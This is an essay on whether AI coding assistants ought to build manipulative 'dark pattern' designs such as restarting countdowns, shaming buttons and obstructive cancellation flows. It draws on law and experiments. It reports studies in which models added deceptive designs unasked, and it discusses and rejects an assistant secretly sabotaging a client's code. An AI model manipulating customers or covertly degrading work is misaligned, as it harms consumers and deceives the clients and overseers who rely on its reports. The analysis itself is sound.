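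The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) supports the proposal for its clearer guardrails in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Freshfields' *The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act* had warned before the proposal was published that new rules could overlap with existing ones and ban features that users value. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a commentary published the same day as the proposal, credits it with turning many valuable ideas into law but questions its scope, coherence and capacity to protect people.

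The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements with an EU dimension. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover data are unavailable. A deferential assistant that warned its client about these fines might well talk the client out of a design more effectively than one that criticized the client's ethics.

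### Amazon Prime and American cancellation law

The United States has no general federal statute on dark patterns, but its subscription law covers some of them. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges.

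In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sued Amazon under this act over its Prime subscription service. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and making it hard for them to cancel. According to the complaint, subscribers had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel, and Amazon itself called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Amazon simplified the process shortly before the FTC sued.

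In September 2025, days before the trial, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The dispute over cancellation went to trial, and Amazon settled within days. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to make cancelling easy and give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime. The FTC said Amazon could no longer use a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which is close to the meditation company's "No thanks, I don't need peace of mind".

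The case gives some support to deference, because a fifteen-year-old statute with general wording was enough to make one of the world's largest companies stop using several of its designs. But Amazon settled, so there was no verdict on whether four pages and six clicks are "simple", and the settlement binds only Amazon. An assistant that received request A after the settlement would know that a similar design had been very expensive for Amazon, but not whether it was illegal.

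The FTC had tried to remove this uncertainty in October 2024 with a rule, often called "click to cancel", that would have made cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect. The court objected to the procedure, because the FTC had skipped a legally required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. The FTC has since begun considering a replacement, but for now it must rely on the general wording of the 2010 act.

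### One design, several legal systems

Whether the law allows six cancellation screens depends on where the subscriber lives. Since July 2022, Germany has required websites that sell subscriptions to consumers to provide a cancellation button leading straight to a page where the customer can confirm. In California, a company may make a retention offer to someone cancelling online, but it must keep a cancel button in view during the offer. Other places have no specific rule. An assistant often does not know where a client's customers are, though it can ask.

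One solution is to follow the strictest law among the client's markets, which many companies do because one page is cheaper to maintain than several. But the deferential view doesn't require this. A client could ask for code that detects each visitor's location and shows one screen where the law requires it and six everywhere else. The assistant would then have to build a page designed to treat people worse wherever the law protects them less.

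A defender can reply that this is what self-government means. Voters in different countries want different balances between protection and commercial freedom, and an assistant that applied German consumer law everywhere would override those preferences. This reply is strong where a legislature has considered a practice and decided to permit it, but much weaker where nobody has decided. The American cancellation rule failed because an agency skipped a procedural step, so its failure is not evidence that Americans want to click through six screens. The reply also has little force in countries whose people cannot vote their legislators out, because it relies on a democratic mandate.

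Even when legislators deliberately decide not to ban something, they don't necessarily approve of it. They leave many wrongs alone because investigating and punishing them would take too many resources or give officials too much power. It is usually legal to lie to a friend, for example. Defenders of deference reply that the client's own conscience should then decide, since nobody appointed the assistant to fill gaps in the law. But conscience is a weak safeguard when the company has already asked for a resetting timer.

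### Designs that arrive before the law

The European Commission concedes that the 2005 directive was written when the market "pre-dated the data and attention economy", subscription-based digital services and in-app purchases. If Goodwin's November 2025 forecast holds, the new act could enter into force by late 2027 and apply twelve months later, some 23 years after the directive. Throughout that period, an assistant that followed only the law could have built engagement loops for adults with few restrictions.

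A great deal of harm may continue while the legislature works. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of their lost time. Better enforcement of existing law could account for part of that sum, so it can't all be attributed to lawful designs.

Defenders of deference can argue that laws made slowly are often better. Streaks may help some people meditate, and a legislature that banned them in their first year of popularity might have destroyed something useful, as Freshfields feared the new act could do. Old laws can also cover new designs better than their age suggests. The directive's general ban on unfair practices has always applied to designs that nobody had thought of in 2005, and delegated acts could keep the new blacklist up to date. Juries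 can apply old liability law to new products, as one in Los Angeles has done with social media.

This is a good answer to the charge that law cannot keep up, but it relies heavily on the general clauses. Blacklists are easy to design around. If a list banned timers that restart, the meditation company could let its offer expire every midnight and launch an almost identical one in the morning. Each offer would really end, but customers would be no better informed. Only a general ban on deceiving or manipulating people is likely to cover this, and a general ban has no list for the assistant to check.

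### Predicting what a court would call manipulation

To apply the "deceive or manipulate" test, an assistant still has to decide what counts as manipulation, which deferring to the law was supposed to make unnecessary. The timer is an easy case because it deceives. The shaming button is harder, since it manipulates people if inducing unwarranted shame is enough, but not if manipulation has to be hidden. The proposal's alternative test, material distortion, also requires a theory of what impairs a decision. The 2005 directive defines distortion as appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a choice she would not otherwise have made. An A/B test could show that the button changes choices, but somebody would still have to decide whether embarrassment impairs people's ability to make an informed decision or only makes the decision less pleasant.

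The best deferential reply is that the assistant can predict what a court would decide, as a lawyer does when advising a client, instead of deciding this for itself. A lawyer may think a button is harmless and still advise that a judge would probably forbid it. If the prediction is wrong, a court can correct it, whereas nobody has the authority to correct an AI company's ethics. The Commission has also published guidance on the 2005 directive, and the proposal would turn that guidance into binding rules, so the assistant would have more than the word "manipulate" on which to base its prediction.

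On that reply, the two tasks really are different, but less so than it first seems. Article 10 has no case law yet, so predicting the first judgments means working out which account of manipulation a sensible judge would find convincing. The assistant would reason in much the same way as one judging the button for itself.

The assistant would also need to decide how much legal doubt to accept. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would forbid the button. "Build whatever the law allows" does not settle this case, because nobody yet knows whether the law allows the button. The assistant could build it and warn the client, or decline until the law is clearer. A sensible threshold for declining would be lower for a design that could empty a vulnerable person's bank account than for one that causes a moment's embarrassment, so the assistant cannot set the threshold without judging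 for itself how bad each harm would be.

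## The view that the assistant shares responsibility for what it builds

The view that opposes deference holds that whoever builds a manipulative design is partly responsible for what it does to people. The meditation company decides that it wants a resetting timer, but the assistant writes the code that restarts it. If an assistant has to judge how bad a harm is before it can apply an unclear law, it will soon have to consider its own part in that harm.

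### Complicity and professional duty

Complicity means making a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set a fairly low bar for it. The helper must act voluntarily, know about the wrongdoing, and either know that she is contributing to it or be at fault for not knowing. She does not have to want the wrong to happen.

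How much blame she deserves is a further matter. Lepora and Goodin make it depend on how bad the wrong is, how far she is responsible for her act, how much the act contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the relation as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

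Responsibility here depends on both how freely the helper acted and what she knew. If robbers coerce a bank teller into helping them, she has no responsibility and so deserves no blame, even though she was complicit. If she helps them freely but does not care whether they succeed, she avoids only the part of the blame that comes from sharing their purpose.

An assistant that codes request A acts knowingly, because the brief states that the timer restarts. It also contributes a great deal, because it writes the whole page. It may not share the company's wish to hurry customers, but under this formula that removes only some of the blame. The wrong to each customer is modest, but there may be thousands of customers. As written, the formula adds the same amount for a shared purpose whether the wrong is trivial or terrible, so it works better as a checklist than as a calculation.

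Software may not be capable of deserving blame. The argument still holds if it can't, because the company that trained the assistant is certainly responsible for its own conduct. The company can find out what clients ask for, earns money from their requests, and can change how the assistant responds. In that case, saying that the assistant shares responsibility means that its maker should hold it to the standard of a decent human designer.

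Human designers already have such standards. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, the public good is the primary consideration and members must avoid harm. Everyone counts as a stakeholder in computing, including people who never hired the professional. An assistant is not a member of any society, but it often does work that a member would otherwise have done. If the meditation company had hired a designer, she might have objected to the timer. If an assistant that never objects replaces her, customers lose the protection she might have given them.

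### Anthropic's constitution on helping others manipulate

Anthropic has written a version of this view into *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should therefore consider the interests of the meditation company's customers even when they give it no instructions, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec does not include them in its ranking of whose instructions to follow.

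The constitution holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people accept, ruling out even white lies. But the honesty rules cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts, so they don't settle the matter of the false timer. When Claude writes "No thanks, I don't need peace of mind" on a button, it is not asserting anything about its own peace of mind or the customer's. A separate part of the document, on avoiding harm, covers whether Claude should help other people deceive or manipulate.

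The split makes sense because a ban on helping with anything deceptive would prevent Claude from compiling a report on manipulation tactics or inventing deceptive scenarios to test the safety of AI systems. Askell and colleagues want it to be able to do both, but not to help someone manipulate another person into self-harm. They also say that Claude should not produce deceptive artifacts, including code, but they would have it decide most cases by weighing harms against benefits.

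Under this split, the rule for request C oddly depends on which model runs the company's retention agent, even though subscribers would read the same sentences either way. If the agent runs on Claude, Claude is talking to subscribers itself, and the company cannot instruct it to create false urgency or exploit their emotions against their interests. If Claude only writes the script for an agent that runs on another developer's model, Claude weighs the harms of those tactics when deciding whether to include them.

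For that weighing, Askell and colleagues list eight considerations. The right-hand column applies them to the six cancellation screens in request A.

| Consideration | The six cancellation screens |
|---|---|
| Probability of harm | High, because the company wants the screens in order to stop people leaving, and some will give up |
| Difference Claude's help makes | Small, because any web developer could build them |
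| Severity, including whether the harm is reversible | Usually low: an unwanted month costs $10, which the company could refund |
| Breadth | Every subscriber who tries to cancel |
| Whether Claude is the direct cause | No, because the company decides to publish the screens |
| Consent | Subscribers have not agreed to the obstacles |
| Claude's responsibility | High if the brief is frank, lower if the company lied about what the screens were for |
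| Vulnerability of those affected | Mixed, since some people take up meditation because they are anxious or unwell |

Claude has to weigh these harms against the benefits, including the economic value of the work. The list gives no weights, so two careful readers could disagree. Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to respect a business's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and to give it less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. On the most natural reading, Claude should build the cancellation page but leave out screens that only tire people. The shaming button is a closer call because it causes so little harm.

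Two further ideas help with close cases. The first is that Claude should meet a higher standard in what it does uninstructed than in what a client explicitly asks for. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on a whim is more culpable than one who does so on the client's orders. The second is that causing harm directly is worse than helping someone else cause it. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a class to a future burglar. Askell and colleagues add that all four may have behaved wrongly, so an instruction lowers the standard but doesn't remove it.

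The other is an exercise in which Claude imagines 1,000 different people sending the same message and chooses the best single response to all of them. Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to combine are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should answer. Claude should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making a dangerous gas, because the wording of that request suggests a harmful purpose. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million intends harm, while others are so harmless or useful that it should help even if most senders do.

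Of 1,000 companies that ask for a preselected annual plan, many will have customers who stay for years. Honest companies that want a price countdown that restarts when it reaches zero are much harder to think of. A teacher might want one for a lesson on dark patterns, but would probably mention the lesson. The assistant is also in effect setting a policy for many shops at once, which makes a small harm on one checkout page more serious than it looks.

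*The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that Anthropic's description of Claude as a good person with practical wisdom obscures the power of the corporation that builds, configures and sells it. Anthropic writes, interprets and can revise the document that describes Claude this way, and a spokesperson acknowledged that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same one. The criticism of the language is fair. It means that people should complain to Anthropic if Claude builds the resetting timer, but it does not show that Claude should build it.

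Publishing a standard also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against their developers' written rules, using the developers' own models and others as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's much shorter 2023 constitution 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with Google's rules 64% of the time. Those models are old, but the gap between rules and behaviour matters here because some assistants have added dark patterns that no client requested.

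### What assistants build when nobody asks for manipulation

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build pages for an imaginary shoe shop with ChatGPT. Half made a product catalogue and half a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant first asked for a basic page and then, in two more rounds, asked ChatGPT to increase sales of the shop's own shoe or newsletter sign-ups. The researchers kept only sessions with neutral prompts, which could not name a design element such as a button, request an operation such as enlarging something, or use words like "force".

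Only six of the 20 first versions contained a deceptive pattern, but all 20 final versions did, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT added discounts, customer testimonials, limited-time offers and low-stock messages, and in a couple of cases a countdown timer or a shaming button. It explained its reasons openly, suggesting, for example, the message "Only a few left!" to create a fear of missing out.

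Krauß and colleagues found only one weak caution across all 20 conversations, that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". This concerned the shop's reputation more than its customers. Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four expressed moral concerns.

The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. Krauß and colleagues counted visual prominence and putting the shop's own shoe first, both of which are common in honest shops. The shop was invented, so it had no real reviews or stock levels for ChatGPT to use, and a developer might have replaced the fake ones before launch. But ChatGPT rarely told anyone to replace them. In one case it suggested adjusting the reviews to reflect real feedback "if available".

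Krauß and colleagues got similar results in a small check that reused five of the participants' sets of prompts with other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two to six patterns per page and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced zero to two, though Gemini sometimes failed to carry out the changes it had proposed. Claude once described its own work as "several aggressive tactics" and advised the user to consider the law and ethics, but still built the page.

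Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, ran a much larger test without human participants. They had four models each generate 15 common parts of a shopping site, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for cancelling a membership. Each model did this six times under each of three sets of instructions, producing a total of 1,080 components. Designers then labelled the components, and the researchers counted a pattern only if at least two designers agreed on it.

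At least one deceptive design appeared in 603 components, or 55.8%. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. The rate varied far more by type of component than by model. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a deceptive design, as did 81.9% of the membership cancellation forms, but only 5.6% of the search panels did. Some cancellation forms listed everything the member would lose. The worst offered a button to pause the membership but none to cancel it.

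With no instruction about whose interests to favour, the rate was 52.5%. It rose to 68.3% when the instructions listed ordinary business goals, such as maximizing sales and reducing abandoned carts. It was 46.7% when the instructions were to follow good usability principles, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues then tried three instructions aimed more directly at the problem, using two of the models and six of the components. The table compares the results with the matching ones from the first study. Each row covers 72 components.

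| Instruction to the model | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| None | 39 (54.2%) |
| Follow usability principles | 41 (56.9%) |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns | 35 (48.6%) |
| Avoid six described kinds of deceptive design | 33 (45.8%) |
| Respect twelve human values, such as autonomy, privacy and informed consent | 28 (38.9%) |

The differences were not statistically significant overall. Gemini accounted for most of the decline, while DeepSeek produced about as many deceptive components under each of the three new instructions as it had with none. Telling a model not to deceive people therefore seems to be a weak remedy.

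These rates also depend on a broad definition. The most common finding in the first study, with 226 instances, was colour used to encourage action, such as a red button meant to create urgency. By that standard, much ordinary shop design is manipulative. The second most common, with 114 instances, was missing information, often a form that collected an email address without explaining how the shop would use it. That is more serious, but it may reflect carelessness. A stricter count would be well below 55.8%, and the models tested are now old, so current ones may do better or worse. The rise under business goals is harder to dismiss, because the designers used the same definition throughout.

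There is less evidence about explicit requests. After their study, Krauß and colleagues asked ChatGPT to invent completely new kinds of deceptive design. It displayed a warning and then supplied eight, including a five-second countdown on trivial choices such as dismissing a pop-up. One conversation proves little, but the contrast with the study is striking. ChatGPT warned about deceptive design when the request named it, but did not flag the same tactics when they appeared in its own work.

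A coding agent that edits a company's whole codebase may behave differently from a chatbot that returns a single page. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a proposal published in June 2026, Lin plans to compare a coding agent, a visual interface generator and a website builder on 600 designs. One of the four prompts asks for a cancellation flow that makes it "as difficult as possible for users to leave". Lin would score each dark pattern by severity, with 1 point for a shaming button, 3 for obstruction and 5 for direct financial harm such as sneaking an item into a basket. The proposal has no results yet, but its scoring would fix a weakness in the earlier studies, which give a bright button and a missing cancel button equal weight.

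### Why refusal misses much of the problem

Suppose that instead of request A, the meditation company had written only, "Build us a checkout page that gets more people to subscribe." An assistant that screened requests for dark patterns would find nothing to refuse, because wanting more subscribers is legitimate. It might then add a countdown timer without being asked.

The assistant has to make design choices because the brief leaves almost everything open. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026), a study of how people build websites by describing them to an AI, explains that when a prompt is abstract, the model determines the layout, colours and content. The client may not know enough about design to notice these choices.

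In request A, the assistant contributes to a wrong that the company has planned. When the assistant invents the timer itself, there may be no wrongdoer for it to assist, because the company never decided to deceive anyone. The assistant, or the company that trained it, is then the main author of the deception. Anthropic likewise holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. By that standard, an assistant that refuses to build a timer on request should not add one unasked.

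The assistant also cannot count on its client to catch the problem. Seventeen of the 20 participants said the person who wrote the prompts, in this case themselves, should answer for the consequences of the page, yet most of them saw nothing wrong with the page. Krauß and colleagues mention earlier interviews in which human designers excused harmful side effects by citing stubborn clients or a duty to follow instructions. If the client trusts the assistant's expertise and the assistant defers to the client's goals, nobody examines the page on the customers' behalf.

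### Refusing, warning, asking and offering something better

Refusing all of request A would be clumsy, because the company needs a checkout page and a way for people to cancel, and most of the code is harmless. Outright refusal makes more sense when nothing in the request is legitimate, as with a page that only pretends to process cancellations.

The assistant can usually build the page without the manipulative feature. It might deliver a checkout with no countdown and tell the company, "I've left out the restarting timer because it would show customers a deadline that isn't real." Under Anthropic's approach, Claude need not give its reasons, but it must make clear that it has left something out. Giving a reason still helps, because it tells the company what would be acceptable. If the introductory price really ends on Friday, the assistant can add a timer that stops on Friday.

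A second possibility is to build what the client asked for and add a warning. Krauß and colleagues suggest that clear warnings might have made their participants think about the side effects, though they did not test this. Someone who wanted more newsletter subscribers and received a pre-ticked box may not have realised that the box was a problem. But the company in request A already knows that its timer restarts, so a warning adds nothing. The warning also reaches only the client, not the people the page will mislead. Building and warning therefore suits designs that the client may not have thought through, or whose harm is small, but it is a poor response to deliberate deception.

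Asking about the purpose helps when the answer would change the design, as it would for the preselected annual plan. The assistant would learn much less by asking why the company wants a shaming button. Askell and colleagues count unnecessary questions as a form of overcaution, and a client who has to defend every design choice will reasonably get annoyed. If the client lies, some of the responsibility shifts to the client, provided the assistant acted sensibly on what it knew.

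Often the most useful response is to offer an honest design that serves the same business goal. Some evidence suggests that models can produce one. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, gave GPT-4o the code of 26 web designs, 22 of them manipulative, and told it to "Make that less manipulative". They fed each answer back with the same instruction, for ten rounds. Results were best after the third round, when the model had fully removed the manipulation in 45% of cases and partly removed it in another 24%. It had also broken the page in 16%.

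With a longer first prompt that included 12 rules based on those mistakes, GPT-4o fully removed the manipulation in 72% of cases and partly removed it in another 19%. Only 3% of the pages broke or contained invented or altered information. But in some redesigns, GPT-4o added a promise that customers could cancel at any time, though nobody had told it this was true. An assistant that replaced a shaming button with a false promise would make the page friendlier but more deceptive, so it also needs to check its alternative against the facts.

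These results look better than those Chen and colleagues got by warning models in advance. The comparison is rough, because the models, designs and scoring all differed, and Schäfer and colleagues mostly chose conspicuous patterns that a change of wording or layout could fix. They left out most kinds of obstruction, which the code of a single page may not reveal. Still, models seem to find manipulation in a finished page more easily than they avoid it while writing one. An assistant could therefore review its own draft before handing it over, whether or not the client has mentioned dark patterns. For the neutral brief, this review is probably more valuable than any rule about refusal.

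### Why the assistant should not quietly do worse work

An assistant that objected to request C could write a deliberately weak retention agent and present it as its best effort. It could also build all six cancellation screens but hide a fault in the third that let people cancel there. Subscribers would benefit, at least until someone fixed the fault, so an assistant that judged actions only by their outcomes might consider either.

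Askell and colleagues rule out sabotage. They want Claude to behave as a "transparent conscientious objector", which may decline all or part of a task but does not secretly withhold effort. The most obvious reason is that sabotage deceives the client, who pays for the work and relies on it. It would be strange for an assistant that objects to misleading customers to mislead its client.

Secrecy also prevents anyone from correcting the assistant when it is wrong. Suppose it weakened the preselected annual plan because it assumed that most subscribers left after two months, when most stayed for years. If it had objected openly, the company could have shown it the figures. After a silent change, the company would see only that sales had fallen, and customers would lose a default that suited them. Honest work would suffer too, because no client could tell whether the assistant had put a bug in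 an ordinary payment form on purpose.

When an assistant refuses openly instead of sabotaging the design, the company learns that it must look for another builder. That is worse for subscribers, but clients cannot use an assistant safely if they have to guess which work it did in good faith.

### Paternalism, and clients who go elsewhere

An assistant that declines to build the resetting timer is not being paternalistic, though some people will call any such refusal that. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. The assistant declines for the customers' sake, and the company remains free to run any honest offer. The refusal doesn't override the customers' choices either, since none of them asked for a false deadline.

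The charge has more force when an assistant refuses to build reminders that subscribers have asked for, because it is then putting its own view of what is good for them ahead of theirs. It can also treat a client with contempt, for example by lecturing a shop owner about the ethics of a brightly coloured button. Askell and colleagues list moralizing, needless warnings and unfounded suspicion among the faults they want Claude to avoid. They regard unhelpfulness as undesirable in itself and never as automatically safe. Researchers have defined deceptive design so broadly that an assistant that objected to everything on their lists would be very hard to work with.

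The other common objection is that refusal achieves nothing, because the client will get the same code from another model or a freelancer. This is often true, since a restarting timer takes only a few lines of code, and Anthropic's own list includes how much difference Claude's help makes. But availability elsewhere reduces the weight of a harm without cancelling it. Otherwise, each of ten willing programmers could point to the other nine as an excuse, and nobody would be responsible for the timer.

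Refusals can also add up. Askell and colleagues observe that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and they want Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands". Dishonest commerce is far less serious, but it also needs designers and programmers who are willing to build it. If the most widely used assistants all decline to write false deadlines, a company that wants one has to make some effort to get it, and an employee may ask why. We don't know how many companies would give up at that point.

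The objection also applies only to clients who are set on manipulation, and the participants in the shoe-shop study were not. They asked for more sales, took what ChatGPT gave them and were mostly pleased with it. If it had given them a clear page with real prices and no invented reviews, few of them would have had reason to look for another assistant.

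## What dark-pattern experiments show about checkout and cancellation designs

An assistant has to know which parts of a checkout page change what customers do before it can leave out the manipulative ones. A design can steer people by concealing something, leading them to reason badly, or making one choice more work than another. Request A includes all three. Researchers have measured these effects by showing randomly chosen people different versions of the same screen, and by tracking what subscribers pay for.

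### A data-protection plan that is hard to decline

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, gave 1,963 American adults an online survey about privacy. At the end, participants read that the researchers had enrolled them in a data-protection and credit-monitoring plan. Unless they declined, the plan would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The plan did not exist, but participants learned this only after deciding whether to accept it.

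The control group saw one screen with a button to accept and a button to decline. In the mild version, the accept button was preselected and marked as recommended, and the only alternative was "Other options". People who chose that had to select a sentence saying they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. In the aggressive version, anyone still trying to decline also had to go through several pages about identity theft, waiting ten seconds on each, and then answer a confusing question about whether they were sure.

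Acceptance was 11.3% on the plain screen, 25.8% with the mild design and 41.9% with the aggressive one. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, more than half of those who accepted with the mild design would probably have declined on the plain screen. The price had no detectable effect on acceptance.

The aggressive design made people angry, and more of them abandoned the survey. The mild design more than doubled acceptance but left people in about the same mood as the plain screen did.

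This experiment tested tactics in bundles. Even the mild version combined a preselected button, a recommendation, a refusal option on another screen and a shaming sentence, so we cannot tell from the totals which of these mattered.

### Tactics tested separately

In their second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz split almost 4,000 people into groups and tested different tactics on them. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language, such as confirmshaming, and messages about how many other people had signed up worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act now did not make them more likely to buy. The researchers also raised the higher price to $38.99 a month, and the price again hardly mattered where they used dark patterns.

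Hidden information and trick questions give people a false idea of what they are agreeing to, so both the hidden-influence view and the trickery account imply that these tactics will work and are wrong. But a person waiting for a ten-second delay to end can see exactly what is obstructing them. A screening rule based only on concealment would therefore miss obstruction, one of the three most effective tactics in the study.

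The failure of the urgent messages is more surprising, since false urgency is the clearest wrong in request A. This result may not carry over to a real shop. Participants hadn't asked for the data-protection plan, and few are likely to have feared missing it, whereas a visitor who already wants a meditation app might care a good deal about losing the introductory price. The timer would still be deceptive even if it didn't increase sales, but an assistant can raise the result with a client who thinks that removing the timer will be expensive.

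### Rejecting cookies in one click or two

Cookie banners, which ask website visitors for permission to track them, allow similar tests on a much larger scale. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a study led by Christine Utz, reported three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors accepted tracking more often when they had a simple choice between yes and no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes had a large effect on what visitors chose. When nothing was ticked in advance, only about one visitor in a thousand allowed every kind of cookie.

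Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, found that removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The study had only 40 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) followed American participants across the web for a week. Participants installed a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with one of six designs and enforced their choices where technically possible. The neutral design let people accept all cookies, reject all, or open the settings. People accepted all cookies on 65% of the sites the researchers sent them to and 61% of those they visited on their own.

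Moving "reject all" into the settings menu reduced rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites and 9.4 points in ordinary browsing. Moving "accept all" to the top of the list raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points, and greying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2. Utz's study had found stronger effects from its nudges, perhaps because they included pre-ticked boxes, which change what happens if a person does nothing rather than only how the choice looks.

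The settings menu makes refusing slower and hides the option. Rejecting took another click, which increased the time people spent by more than half, though from only about seven seconds on a neutral banner. Some people may have decided that privacy was not worth a few more seconds, while others may not have realised that the menu contained a way to refuse. The experiment cannot fully separate these groups, but it shows that placement matters far more than colour. An assistant reviewing its own page should therefore check how many steps each option takes before it checks the button colours.

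Defaults also mattered with cookie banners. In ordinary browsing, closing the banner without choosing was the second most common response, and 52.2% of participants believed that this meant rejecting cookies, although on most American websites it means accepting them. Unlike the participants in the disclosure experiments who knew about a default and still followed it, these people misunderstood the default.

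Farronato and colleagues also estimated that, counting both their preferences and their time, users would be best off with a banner that showed every option plainly and treated closing it as acceptance, because most of these users chose to accept when nobody steered them. A population that cared more about privacy would need a different default. But the estimate supports the earlier test for the preselected annual plan, which was to find out what people choose on a neutral page.

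A single browser setting did much better still, since it spared people from answering the same question on every site. Farronato and colleagues estimated the gain at $3.70 per user per week, compared with the best possible banner whose default everyone understood. Making a screen neutral is only an improvement if people need to see it, so when a client wants six screens, it is worth checking whether each one is needed.

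### Subscribers who keep paying

Customers may be slow to cancel subscriptions even before they face a cancellation flow. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, measured this slowness with data from a large American payment card network. When a bank replaces a card, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new details, so doing nothing ends a subscription that would otherwise continue.

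At the ten services studied, about 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each month around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely after the replacement, so these people had not stopped using their cards. Many had apparently been paying for something they did not want enough to renew.

Einav and colleagues fitted two models to these figures. In the first, subscribers forget or fail to pay attention, so they make an active decision in only 18% of months on average. This raises the services' revenue by 87% compared with what fully attentive subscribers would pay. In the second, subscribers pay attention every month but find changing anything a burden, which raises revenue by 120%. Both models fit the data. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause, but they call the evidence circumstantial.

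The gains vary widely by service. In the inattention model, one service earned 14% more than it would from attentive customers, while another earned 230% more because its subscribers stayed for 14.2 months instead of 3.9. A reminder would help if people forget, and a shorter cancellation flow would help if leaving is a burden. A company that wanted to treat its subscribers fairly could provide both without knowing which cause matters more.

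These estimates take the original subscribers as given, so they cannot show whether automatic renewal puts people off subscribing. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) tested this in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* by randomizing the trial offers that 1.4 million readers saw at the paywall of a large European newspaper. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The researchers also varied the trial's length and price, and followed readers for about two years.

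When the offer renewed automatically, 35% fewer readers took any subscription during the trial period. Both offers required readers to enter the same information, so the difference seems to come from what they expected to happen afterwards. At first the newspaper still gained, because readers offered automatic renewal spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed after the trial. That advantage shrank over time and had reversed after a year. Over the whole period, readers offered automatic renewal were 23% less likely to subscribe at all.

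Those who stayed by default barely used the newspaper's website. Miller and colleagues estimate that a subscriber who wanted to leave had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel. If the meditation company's monthly subscribers were equally slow, one who no longer wanted the app would pay for almost six more months on average, at a cost of about $57:

unwanted months = 0.85 ÷ (1 − 0.85) ≈ 5.7

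That is before anyone adds extra cancellation screens.

Miller and colleagues also estimate that more than four fifths of the readers prone to this inertia knew they were and took it into account. People who read a renewal term before signing up can protect themselves by not subscribing, though they may miss out on a newspaper they would have enjoyed. They can't protect themselves this way from obstacles that weren't disclosed, such as six cancellation screens.

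### Customers who do not complain

Companies often judge a design by its sales and complaints. The mild design in the first experiment would have looked excellent on both measures, while the aggressive one would have drawn many complaints. An assistant therefore shouldn't accept a lack of complaints as evidence that a page treats people well. Removing only the features that annoy customers might leave the most profitable kind of steering in place.

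The newspaper's readers in effect objected to automatic renewal by staying away, which the newspaper could easily have missed. The share of trial customers who went on to pay for at least a month was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal. Miller and colleagues warn that this comparison is misleading because it leaves out everyone who turned the offer down and many who later subscribed in another way, so a company that looked only at its trial customers would conclude that the worse offer was far better.

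The harm also falls unevenly. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated participants were significantly more likely than better educated ones to give in to the mild design. In the 2023 version of the card study, Einav and colleagues estimated more inattention among people who had taken cash advances, which they used as a sign of low financial sophistication. Neither measure can establish that a particular person is vulnerable, because many people without a degree read contracts carefully, and someone may take a cash advance because of a single bad month.

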